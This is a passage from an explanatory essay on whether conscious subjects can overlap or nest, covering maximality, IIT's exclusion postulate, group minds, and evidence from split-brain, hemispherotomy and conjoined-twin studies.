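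Jonathan Simon's "hard problem of the many" uses the puzzle to argue against physicalist theories of consciousness. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, explains his point with global workspace theory, which holds that a brain is conscious if its structure makes information available to many different processes. A workspace that loses one neuron is normally still a workspace, so the near-copies also meet the theory's condition for consciousness. Simon argues that physicalism therefore implies overlapping subjects, that these would have absurd consequences for ethics, and that physicalism must be false.

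A physicalist can accept that one head contains many conscious subjects, deny that the near-copies of the brain exist, or deny that they are conscious. Unger suggests taking dualism more seriously instead. All the overlapping brains in his head, however many there are, might help to sustain a single non-physical mind. Anyone who accepts this view has to explain how such a mind can affect anything physical.

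### Accepting the crowd, or denying that it exists

In *Maximality and Consciousness*, Merricks describes what would follow if there were a crowd of conscious beings in his chair. Some of them would survive a haircut and others would not, so going to the barber would be tantamount to murder. He admits that this may sound silly, but thinks that anyone who finds it silly isn't taking the crowd seriously.

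The worry is less pressing if the members of the crowd share their experiences, as Roelofs proposes. After the haircut, every experience that the vanished beings would have had still occurs, because the survivors have it. This makes the haircut much less like a murder, unless the end of a subject is bad even when no experience is lost. David Lewis suggested in *Many, but Almost One* that we often count things as one when they overlap almost completely, so it can be true, in the ordinary way of counting, that one person is in the chair. But Merricks objects to the existence of the extra beings, and counting them as one doesn't remove any of them.

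In *Why I Have No Hands* (1995), Olson argued that if a person has a hand, there is also such a thing as all of her except the hand, and that this thing would think. He preferred to deny that such parts exist, and concluded that there are no hands. Van Inwagen's answer to the composition question also rules out parts like these.

*Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience* (Sider 2003) points out a drawback of this denial. Once N is gone, the remaining particles of the woman's body make up a human being. If they made up nothing while N was in place, then whether they make up anything depends on N, which is not one of them. Someone who finds it strange for a thing's consciousness to depend on its surroundings may find it just as strange for its existence to depend on them.

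### Maximal properties

Sider thinks that the near-copies exist but are not conscious, much as the chunks inside a boulder are not rocks. He calls such properties *maximal*, which means, roughly, that large parts of a thing with the property don't have it. Michael Burke had suggested in 1994 that our concept of a thinker is maximal.

Sider imagines Mary, who has lost a finger, and Martha, who is exactly like her but has all her fingers. "Martha-minus" is all of Martha except the corresponding finger. It matches Mary atom for atom, but Sider says it isn't conscious, though Mary is. He asks what evidence we could have for this, since Martha-minus has a working brain, laughs and talks whenever Martha does, and so passes our usual tests for consciousness. He concludes that our reason for denying that it is conscious must lie in the concept of consciousness, which applies only to the largest candidate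 in the vicinity.

He supports this by imagining a world that contains only an exact duplicate of Martha-minus. The duplicate would presumably be conscious, because it has a working brain and is not part of a larger person. Since it is intrinsically just like Martha-minus, the difference between them must lie in their surroundings.

Merricks replies that Sider has only changed the vocabulary. Suppose we say that something is *conscious\** if it has everything that consciousness involves except, perhaps, being the largest such thing around. Martha-minus is then conscious\*, and things feel the same to it as they do to Martha. Martha couldn't tell by introspection that she was conscious and not merely conscious\*. *The Many-Subjects Argument against Physicalism* makes a similar point about ethics, since a state that differs only trivially from consciousness would seem to matter about as much.

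This objection is decisive if the question is how many subjects there are, since on Sider's view there is something it is like to be Martha-minus. He can explain why we are right to *say* that one conscious being is in the chair, but his explanation doesn't reduce the number of subjects.

The rule also applies less widely than it seems to. In *Functionalism and maximalism*, Pruss (2019) argues against it using a version of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. In Pruss's version, a bored clerk does this with one stylus and one wax tablet. A functionalist should say that the clerk, stylus and tablet together form a conscious system that understands Chinese. But the clerk is a large part of that system, and since he is bored, he is conscious too.

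Merricks suggests how Sider could answer. He takes the maximality rule to exclude only parts that have "the same thoughts" as the whole. The clerk's thoughts differ from the system's, so the clerk is not a counterexample. But the rule then allows billions of conscious cells to make up a conscious animal, since no cell thinks what the animal thinks. Anyone who wants to exclude conscious neurons or conscious nations needs a stronger rule.

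### Swarms of bees and tiny crews

In the 1967 paper now known as *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam stipulated that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that are each capable of feeling it. He said this was to prevent swarms of bees from counting as single pain-feelers, and gave no other reason.

Read strictly, the clause doesn't rule out the near-copies. The woman's brain divides into N and everything else. Since N doesn't feel pain, the clause allows the rest to feel it. The clause bans wholes made up of subjects, while maximality bans slightly smaller versions of the same subject, so neither can replace the other.

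The case of the inhaled organism comes from a story Ned Block told in reply to Putnam in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). In a distant part of the universe, people far smaller than our elementary particles build spacecraft the size of those particles. The crews fly them so that they behave exactly like electrons, protons and other particles. A traveller from Earth settles there, eating the local food and breathing the local air. After some years, her body consists entirely of crewed spacecraft, but her neurons still fire as they used to, and she still talks about what she sees.

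By Putnam's clause, she can no longer feel pain. Block found this implausible, because the replacement has not changed the chemistry or biology of her brain. A defender of the clause could insist that she has lost her experiences without any change in what she says. But the clause doesn't specify when this happened. If it applies only to wholes made up entirely of subjects, she loses all her experiences when her last ordinary particle is replaced.

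Block also doubted that a nation of people could have experiences by imitating a brain's functional organisation, so he did not conclude that anything with the right organisation is conscious. His two judgements are consistent if what matters is whether the system still has a brain with its usual biology. In that case, the reason to doubt that the nation has experiences is that it lacks such a brain, not that its members are conscious, and a ban on conscious parts is based on the wrong feature.

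The result is different under IIT's exclusion rule, under which only the system with the highest φs among overlapping systems is conscious. If the crew members have brains like ours, each contains a highly integrated system, and so does the traveller. Their systems overlap with hers because their brains are inside her neurons, so they can't all be subjects. She feels nothing if the crew members' systems have higher φs than hers, but if hers is higher, everyone on board the spacecraft that make up her complex loses consciousness on entering her brain. Either result is hard to accept, since she and the crews would all go on describing their experiences as before.

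### The case for a conscious United States

Schwitzgebel tests the same rules on a real system, the United States. The country takes in goods, expels waste and guards its borders, and he thinks it responds to threats and opportunities at least as intelligently as a small mammal. A census gives it information about itself. Materialists readily ascribe experience to rabbits, and many would ascribe it to an alien with a strange body if it behaved in a sophisticated way. Schwitzgebel thinks the United States probably has whatever feature they rely on in those cases.

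Many people will answer that a country isn't the kind of thing that feels. Mørch cites experiments by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008) in which people strongly resisted ascribing experience to agents composed of other agents, even when they would ascribe it to other systems very unlike humans. This shows that the reaction is common but not that it is reliable. A materialist who trusts it has to explain why it should outweigh the features that led her to count the rabbit as conscious.

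If no subject can have subjects among its parts, a nation can't be a subject, because its citizens are conscious. But this argument is circular if the only reason to accept the rule is that it excludes nations and swarms. Schwitzgebel makes much the same complaint about the exclusion postulate of integrated information theory (IIT). He considers the postulate stipulated and unsupported by argument or evidence.

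IIT's defenders do have an answer about nations. *An Integration of Integrated Information Theory with Fundamental Physics* (Barrett, 2014) quotes Christof Koch and Tononi's reply to Searle, who had accused the theory of spreading consciousness over everything like jam. They say there is "my consciousness, your consciousness, but nothing in between". As with the two friends, the nation is far less integrated than the people in it. This gives a materialist a better reason than Putnam had to doubt that the nation is conscious, but concluding that it has no experience also requires the exclusion rule.

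### A brain in a very large grid

All the rules that forbid nesting face a common objection. They make it depend on a thing's surroundings whether the thing has experience.

Philosophers call a property *intrinsic* if having it is only a matter of what the thing itself is like. Height is intrinsic, because nobody can change a woman's height merely by changing what is around her. Being the tallest person in the room is *extrinsic*, because she stops being the tallest if someone taller walks in. Consciousness seems to be intrinsic too. If the oxygen disappeared from the room, the woman would pass out, but only because the lack of oxygen would affect her brain. If her brain were somehow unaffected, she would presumably stay conscious.

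Mørch argues that IIT makes consciousness depend on comparison with other things, like being the tallest in the room. One of her examples is a patient whose hemispheres surgeons have disconnected. Suppose each hemisphere has its own stream of experience, as some researchers think. If the connecting fibres healed, the two hemispheres together would at some point become more integrated than either was alone, and IIT implies that their separate streams would then end. According to Mørch, this need not involve any change within the hemispheres. In a real patient it surely would, because the healed fibres would carry signals into both, so a critic could attribute the loss to those signals.

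Her other example avoids this difficulty. In IIT, a grid of similar elements, each connected to its neighbours in the same way, can become more integrated without limit as it grows. If ten brains were connected in such a grid, the grid would be far less integrated than any of the brains, so each brain would contain a subject and the grid would not be one. As engineers added more brains, the grid's integration would slowly rise while each brain's stayed the same. Eventually, perhaps with the trillionth brain, the grid would become more integrated than any of them.

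At that moment, every one of the brains loses its experience. Suppose one of them is the woman's, and the last connection is made so far away that no signal from it has reached her. Her neurons fire just as they would have otherwise, and she turns a page and remarks on the red cover, but she no longer experiences anything. If somebody far away unplugs the last connection, her experience returns.

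Tononi points out that real connections are always noisy, and that any noise would stop the grid's integration from growing once the grid reached some size. That may well protect human brains. Mørch answers that a grid without noise still seems possible in principle, and that even a real grid might become more integrated than subjects simpler than us. Tononi's point is a reason not to expect the loss in practice, but it doesn't remove the dependence on distant events.

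Other theories share IIT's problem. A global workspace theorist can exclude the near-copies by saying that only the *largest* workspace is conscious, but whether a workspace is the largest depends on what else is attached. Mørch concludes that nearly every theory of consciousness has to give up one of the following claims.

- Consciousness is intrinsic.
- Conscious systems don't overlap.
- Consciousness is constituted by more fundamental properties.

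She considers two kinds of theory that could keep all three. One would tie consciousness to a workspace of some exact size, which is implausible because brains differ. The other would tie it to the *smallest* system that qualifies, since whether a system is the smallest depends only on what is inside it. But a child's brain starts with a small workspace that grows. If only the smallest counted, the child's consciousness could never become richer as the larger workspace formed around it.

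### What "intrinsic" might mean

Sider replies by giving up the first claim. He thinks it is obvious, once we consider Martha-minus, that consciousness is extrinsic. He can accept this easily because, on his view, Martha-minus lacks only the description "conscious". He agrees that a single atom couldn't make the difference between having the experiences he enjoys and having those of a doorknob. IIT's defenders can't use this reply, because in the grid the woman does go from having such experiences to having those of a doorknob.

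Critics have said that exclusion contradicts IIT's axiom that experience is intrinsic. Barrett and colleagues reply that "intrinsic" here means independent of any outside observer's point of view. It doesn't mean that surrounding matter can make no difference. Mørch had already offered a similar defence. She reads the axiom as saying that experience exists *for itself*, which leaves room for it to depend on other things.

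So the theory probably doesn't contradict itself. But being the tallest person in a room is also independent of observers, since anyone with a tape measure would get the same answer. The reply shows that exclusion is compatible with an axiom about observers, but it doesn't make what happens to the woman in the grid any easier to believe.

Special relativity may also pose a problem. Barrett (2014) holds that a true measure of integrated information, like any fundamental quantity in physics, must not depend on anyone's frame of reference. Mørch describes the brains as losing their experience the instant the last one joins. But according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. They could then disagree about whether the woman was still conscious when she reached the end of a certain word. The disagreement would last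 only a tiny fraction of a second, but an observer-independent theory needs a rule to remove it.

Mørch thinks the distance itself should not worry us too much. People find action at a distance strange, but no influence travels to the woman in this case. Only a comparison changes, as when someone stops being the tallest person in a huge hall because a taller person enters at the far end. This is a fair point about comparisons, but experience doesn't seem to be a comparison.

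Mørch shows that dropping exclusion and letting every integrated system be a subject wouldn't fully solve the problem. An investigator calculates a system's integration while holding the things around it in their present state, and a change in those background conditions can change the result even if it has no actual effect on the system. The amount of integration is therefore partly extrinsic, however one treats overlaps. A theory without this feature would do better in that respect, and Mørch says that global workspace theory doesn't obviously have it.

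She prefers to give up the third claim and combine IIT with the fusion view that she and Seager hold. Maximal integration would then *cause* small subjects to fuse, by a law of nature, but would not be identical to the resulting experience. Experience could still be intrinsic, because something intrinsic can have an outside cause. But this requires a basic law that physicists could never detect, and in the grid that law would have to act over any distance, which is harder to accept for a cause than for a comparison.

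In *Is IIT compatible with Russellian panpsychism?*, Mørch also considers changing the exclusion rule so that a neuron in the woman's cortex would be conscious only as part of her. The neuron would have experience in it, but there would be nothing it is like to be the neuron. This view is milder than IIT's, under which such a neuron has no experience of its own, but it still prevents one subject from being part of another.

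### Whether experience supports exclusion

IIT's exclusion rule has such strange consequences that it needs strong support. The theory's defenders base the rule on an axiom about experience. In *On the Axiomatic Foundations of the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2018), the philosopher Tim Bayne doubts that all of the theory's axioms are self-evident, and exclusion is one he questions.

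The account of unity that Bayne developed with Chalmers suggests one reason for doubt. On that account, the woman's total experience includes an experience of the book and another of the birdsong. Both have less content than the total experience and occur at the same time as it, so it isn't generally true that one experience excludes another with less content. A defender would have to limit the axiom to the experiences of *other subjects*, which introspection doesn't reveal.

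The step from experience to matter is also doubtful. Her visual field may well have definite limits, but it doesn't follow that only one experience can occur in a given region of her brain. Similarly, a map of France has definite borders, but someone can still print a map of Paris with equally definite borders for someone else to use.

Exclusion also helps explain how people lose consciousness in dreamless sleep. The brain is still somewhat integrated then, so if every integrated system were conscious, sleepers would be conscious too. With exclusion, a defender of IIT can say that the sleeping brain as a whole has become less integrated than smaller systems within it. Mørch notes that without exclusion, a defender could say instead that sleepers have dim experiences which they forget, a reply she finds somewhat ad hoc but coherent. Someone could therefore accept exclusion for what it explains,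 without claiming to find it in her own experience.

### What it costs to let subjects nest

Wilber and Coin Curvo allow subjects to contain other subjects. On their view, a part keeps its interior when a larger whole forms around it, as a cell does when it joins a body. They can therefore count both Block's traveller and her crews as subjects. They can also avoid the crowd of overlapping subjects, because only natural wholes have interiors, and the woman without N is not a natural whole.

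But it would be a subject if N died. The same neurons, arranged in the same way, would then make up a subject, though they don't while N is alive. So on the layered view, at least at the edges of things, whether something is a subject depends on its surroundings, which is what critics object to in exclusion. The view's defenders have trouble with candidates almost exactly the woman's size, though not with subjects far below her in the hierarchy.

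Defenders of combination can avoid this dependence. They can say that if a brain without N would be a subject on its own, it is one now, whatever is next to it. Likewise, the woman in the grid keeps seeing her book even if the grid comes to have experiences too. *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* allows the whole solar system to inherit its parts' experiences, so it is no objection to this view that the United States would have experiences too. Whether the country has anything like a point of view is a separate question about how it is organised.

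In exchange, they have to accept many overlapping subjects, and the effects of this on self-knowledge. Roelofs devotes a chapter to this problem, which arises because large overlapping parts of a person seem able to think about themselves. When the woman thinks "I am reading", billions of things think so, and they are all right. If she thinks "I have N among my parts", most of them are right and one is wrong. This hardly matters for near-copies, since nothing she cares about depends on N. It matters more in Olson's case, because if her head is a subject that shares her thoughts, then "I have feet" is true of her and false of her head, and nothing in the thought itself settles whose thought it is.

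Miller (2017) sets out a deeper difficulty in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?* He calls a group of experiences *bounded* if they are had together and none of them is had together with anything outside the group. James's remark that there are absolute breaches between minds suggests that every subject's experiences are bounded. Suppose that a woman sees a book and hears birds, while a part of her brain is a subject that only sees the book. If the part shares her experience of the book, that experience is had together with her experience of the birdsong, so the part's experience isn't bounded and the part isn't a subject. If the part's experience is bounded, the woman doesn't have the two experiences together, and so she isn't a subject.

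The argument is valid, and it applies to subjects of any size. Miller prefers to answer it by making unity relative to a subject. The sight of the book and the sound of the birds are together for the woman but not for the part. This fits well with Roelofs's claim that a limit on one subject need not be a limit on another. It also means that "had together" describes experiences only in relation to a subject. That strengthens the objection that Miller's proposal about phenomenal bonding uses togetherness to explain the larger subject when togetherness already presupposes that subject.

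Machines may make the choice between these views clearer than brains do. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes an orbiting computer called Aleph that is linked to 200 humanoid robots, on the assumption that computers can be conscious. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only relay what their cameras and microphones pick up, there is presumably one mind with many sense organs. If each robot does all its own thinking, there are presumably 200 minds. If the work moved from Aleph to the robots a little at a time, an exclusion rule would require one mind to give way to many at some exact point, although the machines just before and after it would be almost the same. Someone who allows nesting can say that during part of the transition, Aleph with its robots is a subject and so is each robot, but must still say how much a robot has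 to do for itself, and how freely it has to exchange information with the rest, before either claim is true.

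## How closely parts must be linked: evidence from divided and joined brains

No one has built Aleph, but surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of some people's brains, and one pair of twins has grown up with their brains linked. These cases are the closest available test of whether parts must be aware of one another to make up a subject. Investigators can measure how much information the parts share, but they can only infer which experiences occur together from speech and hand movements.

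### The split-brain operation

The hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick band of nerve fibres. *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* estimates that it has 170 to 190 million fibres, based on a study from 1954, while Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, gives about 250 million. Surgeons cut the callosum to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between hemispheres. In some patients they also cut smaller bundles, but they leave the structures beneath the cortex intact, so the hemispheres never lose all contact.

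Patients seemed so normal afterwards that the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the callosum was for. According to *A little history goes a long way*, he began with cats and monkeys. He cut the callosum and also the crossing of their optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. He then trained an animal with one eye covered and tested it with the other eye covered. The second hemisphere generally had not learned what the first had.

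In the 1960s Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga began testing a small group of patients. Whatever a person sees to the left of the point she is looking at goes to her right hemisphere, which also controls her left hand. Speech usually depends on the left hemisphere. An experimenter can therefore show something to one hemisphere and ask for a response that depends on the other.

*Split-Brain* (De Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reviews the results. Patients could name a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object with the left hand. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why.

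*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which another patient, J.W., saw "hot" on one side and "dog" on the other. His left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a sausage in a bun. This is like James's sentence with two words instead of twelve. Each word affected what J.W. drew, but nothing he did showed that anyone had put them together.

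The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter takes this lack of integration as a sign of two agents. In The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, she imagines sending messages and getting replies that each show an understanding of the latest message but not of what the messages mean together. The sender would suspect that each message was reaching a different person. Schechter also describes a patient who can't name a key shown on his left until his left hand has pointed to a picture of one. The information seems to have left his brain through his hand's movement and come back in through his eyes.

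Other results fit this account less well. Split-brain patients behave normally in company and say they feel unchanged. De Haan and colleagues also list laboratory tasks that patients can do across the midline. Most can't tell whether a shape on the left matches one on the right, but they can tell whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would join up if extended, and whether a dot seems to jump from one side to the other. All the patients tested so far can report, even in words, that something has appeared on the left and where it appeared. Earlier patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't say what it was.

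### One perceiver or two

Yair Pinto and his colleagues used findings of this kind to challenge the standard account. In *Split brain* (2017), they report extensive tests of two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery. As in earlier studies, the patients couldn't compare stimuli across the two halves of the visual field. But they knew when something had appeared anywhere in view, and did far better than chance at reporting its location, orientation and identity. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words. This was true even on trials where they felt confident, and Pinto's group took confidence as a sign of conscious perception. The group concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

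On this view, an article on OUPblog explains, one agent perceives the whole visual field and controls the whole body, but the streams from the left and right stay separate. De Haan and colleagues compare this to watching a film whose sound and pictures are out of sync. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) later argued in *Visual integration across fixation* that the operation splits automatic visual processes but leaves conscious ones unified.

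Volz and colleagues replied that two perceivers could produce the 2017 results by *cross-cueing*, in which activity in one hemisphere causes a signal that the other picks up. A movement of the eyes or face, too small for an experimenter to notice, could convey where something had appeared. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed the numbers 2 to 9, one at a time, to the left visual field of a patient, L.B. He named them correctly but took longer with larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one of the numbers stood out.

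Other mechanisms besides cross-cueing might explain the results, since either hemisphere can control either hand for simple pointing, and pathways beneath the cortex can carry rough information about location. Pinto's group objected that patients pointed to a location about as fast whether or not the answer had to cross the midline. Volz and colleagues replied that these patients had had years to practise, and that Pinto's group hadn't published reaction times for most of the experiments with spoken answers. The confidence ratings don't settle the dispute either, since a person can be sure of an answer she reached through a cue.

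Volz and colleagues also think there is direct evidence for two streams of visual consciousness. In a 1985 experiment, split-brain patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, which people with an intact callosum could not do. In a 1994 experiment, patients found a visual target about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides instead of one, while healthy people were no faster. These results are good evidence that the separated hemispheres can work independently, but weaker evidence that there are two subjects, because it isn't clear how much of a visual search is conscious.

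In 2020, de Haan and colleagues agreed that the evidence could not show whether a split-brain patient has one first-person perspective or two, and that the answer might be somewhere in between. The group included researchers from both sides of the debate, among them Pinto, Volz, Schechter and Tim Bayne.

### One centimetre of callosum

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on four new patients. Three, N.R., T.J. and L.J., had lost the whole callosum. In the fourth, B.T., surgeons had left about a centimetre of the splenium, the part at the back that researchers usually associate with vision. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected B.T. to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he touched. The table gives the number of correct answers in the main tests.

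| Test | B.T. (1 cm left) | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a touch, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch, using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Count fingers seen on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | no result |
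| Count fingers seen on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | no result |

B.T. showed no sign of disconnection in any test. The others showed the classic pattern of disconnection, and Bekir and colleagues found no evidence of the unified control that Pinto's group had reported. N.R. was a partial exception, since he could arrange coloured blocks and follow spoken commands well with either hand.

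T.J.'s case shows that spoken reports can be misleading. She said she felt nothing in her left hand when it held an object, so the experimenters stopped the test after one trial. Yet when they touched her left hand, she could point to the spot with her left thumb. When she couldn't arrange blocks into patterns with her right hand, she said something was wrong with her vision, but she then quickly completed most of the patterns with her left hand.

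Brain scans also suggest that a small remnant of the corpus callosum is enough to keep the hemispheres coordinated. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres remained widely coordinated after partial cuts, even with only a centimetre of splenium left, whereas complete cuts severely disrupted it. Some coordination can survive even a complete cut. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* discusses a patient whose brain activity still spanned both hemispheres four decades after surgery, probably through pathways beneath the cortex.

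Bekir and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were short and that B.T. is a single case. They first saw him almost six years after his operation, so he may have had symptoms that disappeared as his brain reorganised. Some earlier patients with only part of the splenium left had selective disconnections within months of surgery. One of them may have kept a smaller piece than B.T., and Bekir and colleagues suggest there could be a threshold below which the brain can't compensate.

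Bekir and colleagues define "functional unity" as the absence of disconnection symptoms, so B.T. has unity in the sense that his hemispheres share information. The university went further than these results when it claimed, in the headline of its announcement, that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". A centimetre of callosum also isn't a minimal connection by ordinary standards, since it probably contains more than ten million fibres, while an optic nerve has about a million. The hemispheres apparently need far fewer links than anatomists had assumed, but this doesn't show that a handful would be enough.

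### Cortex cut off from the world

A split-brain operation leaves both hemispheres connected to the body. Hemispherotomy, a treatment for very severe epilepsy, is more drastic. Surgeons disconnect the damaged cortex, often a whole hemisphere, from the rest of the brain but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient, usually a child, recovers and can use the other hemisphere to describe her experiences. The isolated cortex cannot produce any report, because it no longer controls any part of the body.

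In 2020 Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether such cortex could be an "island of awareness", with experiences that neither depend on the outside world nor affect it, and that might resemble dreams. All three contributed to *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), which used scalp recordings to study the cortex's electrical activity in ten awake children before and after surgery. Surgeons isolated an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and a large area at the back and side in the other three.

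After surgery, the isolated cortex produced strong waves slower than two cycles a second, much like those of deep sleep. Colombo and colleagues also measured how steeply the signal's power falls as frequency rises, which is a good guide to whether people are conscious in sleep and under anaesthesia. When compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the isolated cortex had values between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, while the other hemisphere had values closest to wakefulness. One recording was made almost three years after surgery, so the pattern can last.

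Both hemispheres had lost their connections to each other, but only the isolated one's activity slowed significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the main cause was the loss of signals from beneath the cortex. A hemisphere can apparently stay awake without the other, but not without the thalamus and brainstem. So if a piece of cortex loses its experiences when surgeons isolate it, this may be because it no longer receives the signals that normally keep it awake. The loss wouldn't show that the piece is too small to be a subject, or that a subject must include both hemispheres.

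Slow waves make experience less likely but don't rule it out. In studies that Colombo and colleagues cite, people woken from non-REM sleep reported dreams between 12% and 45% of the time. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be conscious despite strong slow waves. Electrodes on the scalp may also miss a small region more active than its surroundings. The isolated cortex is not in ordinary sleep, because its waves are smaller and slower than those of ordinary sleep and it lacks sleep spindles, short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus. Colombo and colleagues conclude that it probably has reduced awareness or none.

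Scans of blood flow have given more ambiguous results. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) presents its scans as evidence of reduced consciousness. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after hemispherotomy, in eight of whom the isolated hemisphere could be analysed. In those hemispheres, activity still rose and fell together across the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember. But the network had partly lost its usual tendency to become less active when activity elsewhere rose.

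Bauer and colleagues regard this network as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Even its necessity is doubtful. Colombo and colleagues point out that psychedelic drugs can disrupt the network while a person has vivid experiences, and that it can persist under general anaesthesia. Both groups suggest stimulating the isolated cortex and measuring how varied its response is, as researchers already do with brain-injured patients. A varied response would be much better evidence for an island of awareness than any available now.

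### Linked twins and octopus arms

Krista and Tatiana Hogan are Canadian twins joined at the head. According to The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, they have one continuous skull containing four hemispheres. The Week's *A bond like no other* reports that brain images show a thin line between the two brains. Their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, calls this line a thalamic bridge and believes it joins one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most signals from the senses to the cortex, so the bridge might let one twin receive signals from her sister's eyes or skin.

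The most striking evidence comes from the family. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) quotes their accounts of one girl looking at a toy while the other, who couldn't see it, reached over and grabbed it. At other times, when nobody was speaking, Tatiana would suddenly say "Stop that!" and smack her sister.

These are observations and reports, not controlled experiments. Two children who are never apart could learn to read each other's slightest movements, much as split-brain patients may learn to cue themselves. In a proper test, researchers would show one twin randomly chosen objects, block sounds and movements that might reveal what they were, and count the other twin's correct answers over many trials.

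Even perfect scores would show only that information crosses the bridge. Krista might have her own experience that resembled Tatiana's, as two people can watch the same broadcast separately. *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) accepts that practical tests can't directly show whether the twins share experiences, but argues that the twins most likely do, because the brain processes particular contents in particular places. This argument is persuasive if an experience occurs wherever the brain processes its content. If an experience also depends on how the rest of the brain uses that content, the twins would have two separate experiences, since each has her own brain.

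If the twins share an experience, James was wrong to think that no mind has another's thought. Roelofs's weaker rule, that only overlapping subjects can share experiences, would still hold if the shared experience belonged to tissue that is part of both girls. Even then, the twins would not be an example of nesting, because neither is part of the other, and nothing in the reports suggests a third subject that includes them both.

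Even without surgery, an octopus's parts are more loosely linked than ours. Most of its roughly 500 million neurons are in its arms, and comparatively few fibres connect the arms to the brain. An arm disconnected from the brain can still pull away from a harmful touch and make reaching movements. But an intact octopus can learn to guide an arm by sight, so its brain has some control over the arm. The arm is a reasonable candidate for a subject within a subject, but withdrawing and reaching may not require any experience.

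### Five readings of the split brain

Thomas Nagel was one of the first philosophers to write about split-brain patients. *phenomenal disunities in the split brain* quotes his 1971 remark that the idea of "a single subject of experience and action" is in difficulties. Nagel thought the right hemisphere did too much to be dismissed as an automaton. The patients seemed too divided in experiments to have one mind and too well coordinated in daily life to have two. He concluded that such a person has no whole number of minds.

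In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, Schechter argues that some human beings have more than one conscious mind. On her view, a split-brain patient is one person with two minds that do not share all their experiences. This view fits the laboratory results well. It can also explain the patients' ordinary behaviour, because both minds have the same body, the same past and mostly the same surroundings, though critics will still find the coordination between the two minds surprising.

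Another possible reading is that the patient has one mind in daily life and two during an experiment. A review of Schechter's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that this is less odd than it sounds, because a mind could appear suddenly if it is a pattern of activity. But the callosum is still cut in daily life, so a defender of this reading has to explain how two disconnected hemispheres could then support a single mind.

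Bayne has proposed that a split-brain patient has a single stream of consciousness that switches between the hemispheres as attention moves. This would help explain some results with composite faces, which show half of one person's face on the left and half of another's on the right. De Haan and colleagues report that patients who had to name the face mostly relied on the right half, and those who had to match it to a sample mostly relied on the left half, whichever hand they used. Tasks that occupy both hemispheres at once are harder for Bayne to explain. He has to say that one hemisphere does its share unconsciously, or that the stream switches too quickly for the experimenters to notice.

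A single subject might also experience everything at once but be unable to use it all together. Bayne and Chalmers took this possibility seriously, since it allows a patient to lose access unity but keep phenomenal unity. On this view, J.W. would have a single experience of both "hot" and "dog", although he could neither draw a hot dog nor say what he saw. Nothing he did was evidence of such an experience, so the main reason to believe he had one is a prior conviction that a subject's experiences must be unified.

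### Whether partial unity is conceivable

Michael Lockwood and Susan Hurley discussed another possibility, that a patient's consciousness might be only partly unified. Suppose J.W. is anxious during the test. He experiences "hot" together with the anxiety, and "dog" together with the same anxiety, but he doesn't experience "hot" and "dog" together. Anxiety is a plausible link because emotion depends partly on structures that the surgeons left intact.

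This is not contradictory. A house in a valley may be within earshot of a farm on each side, though people at the two farms can't hear each other. "Experienced together with" might be a relation of the same kind. It is much harder to imagine what partial unity would be like. If we try to imagine both words along with the anxiety, we either put them in one experience or picture two people. But as Roelofs said of the air in a room, our minds unite whatever we imagine, so this difficulty doesn't show that partial unity is impossible.

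Hurley raised a more serious difficulty. If each hemisphere had its own anxiety, exactly like the other's, J.W. would have two separate streams rather than one partly unified consciousness. Yet "hot" together with anxiety would feel the same in either case, as would "dog" together with anxiety. The cases therefore can't be told apart by introspection, and we would need a theory of when activity in a brain amounts to one experience rather than two. Tononi's early paper on IIT, *An information integration theory of consciousness*, attributes shared emotional arousal to common signals from beneath the cortex, but such signals could produce either one anxiety or two.

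If we count one subject per unified experience rather than per human being, a partly unified J.W. is two overlapping subjects who share an anxiety. Miller's argument about bounded experiences would rule out both of them unless, as he prefers to say, experiences are together only relative to a subject. The Hogan twins would raise the same problem if they shared even one experience, though few people would then call them a single subject.

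### Cutting the callosum one fibre at a time

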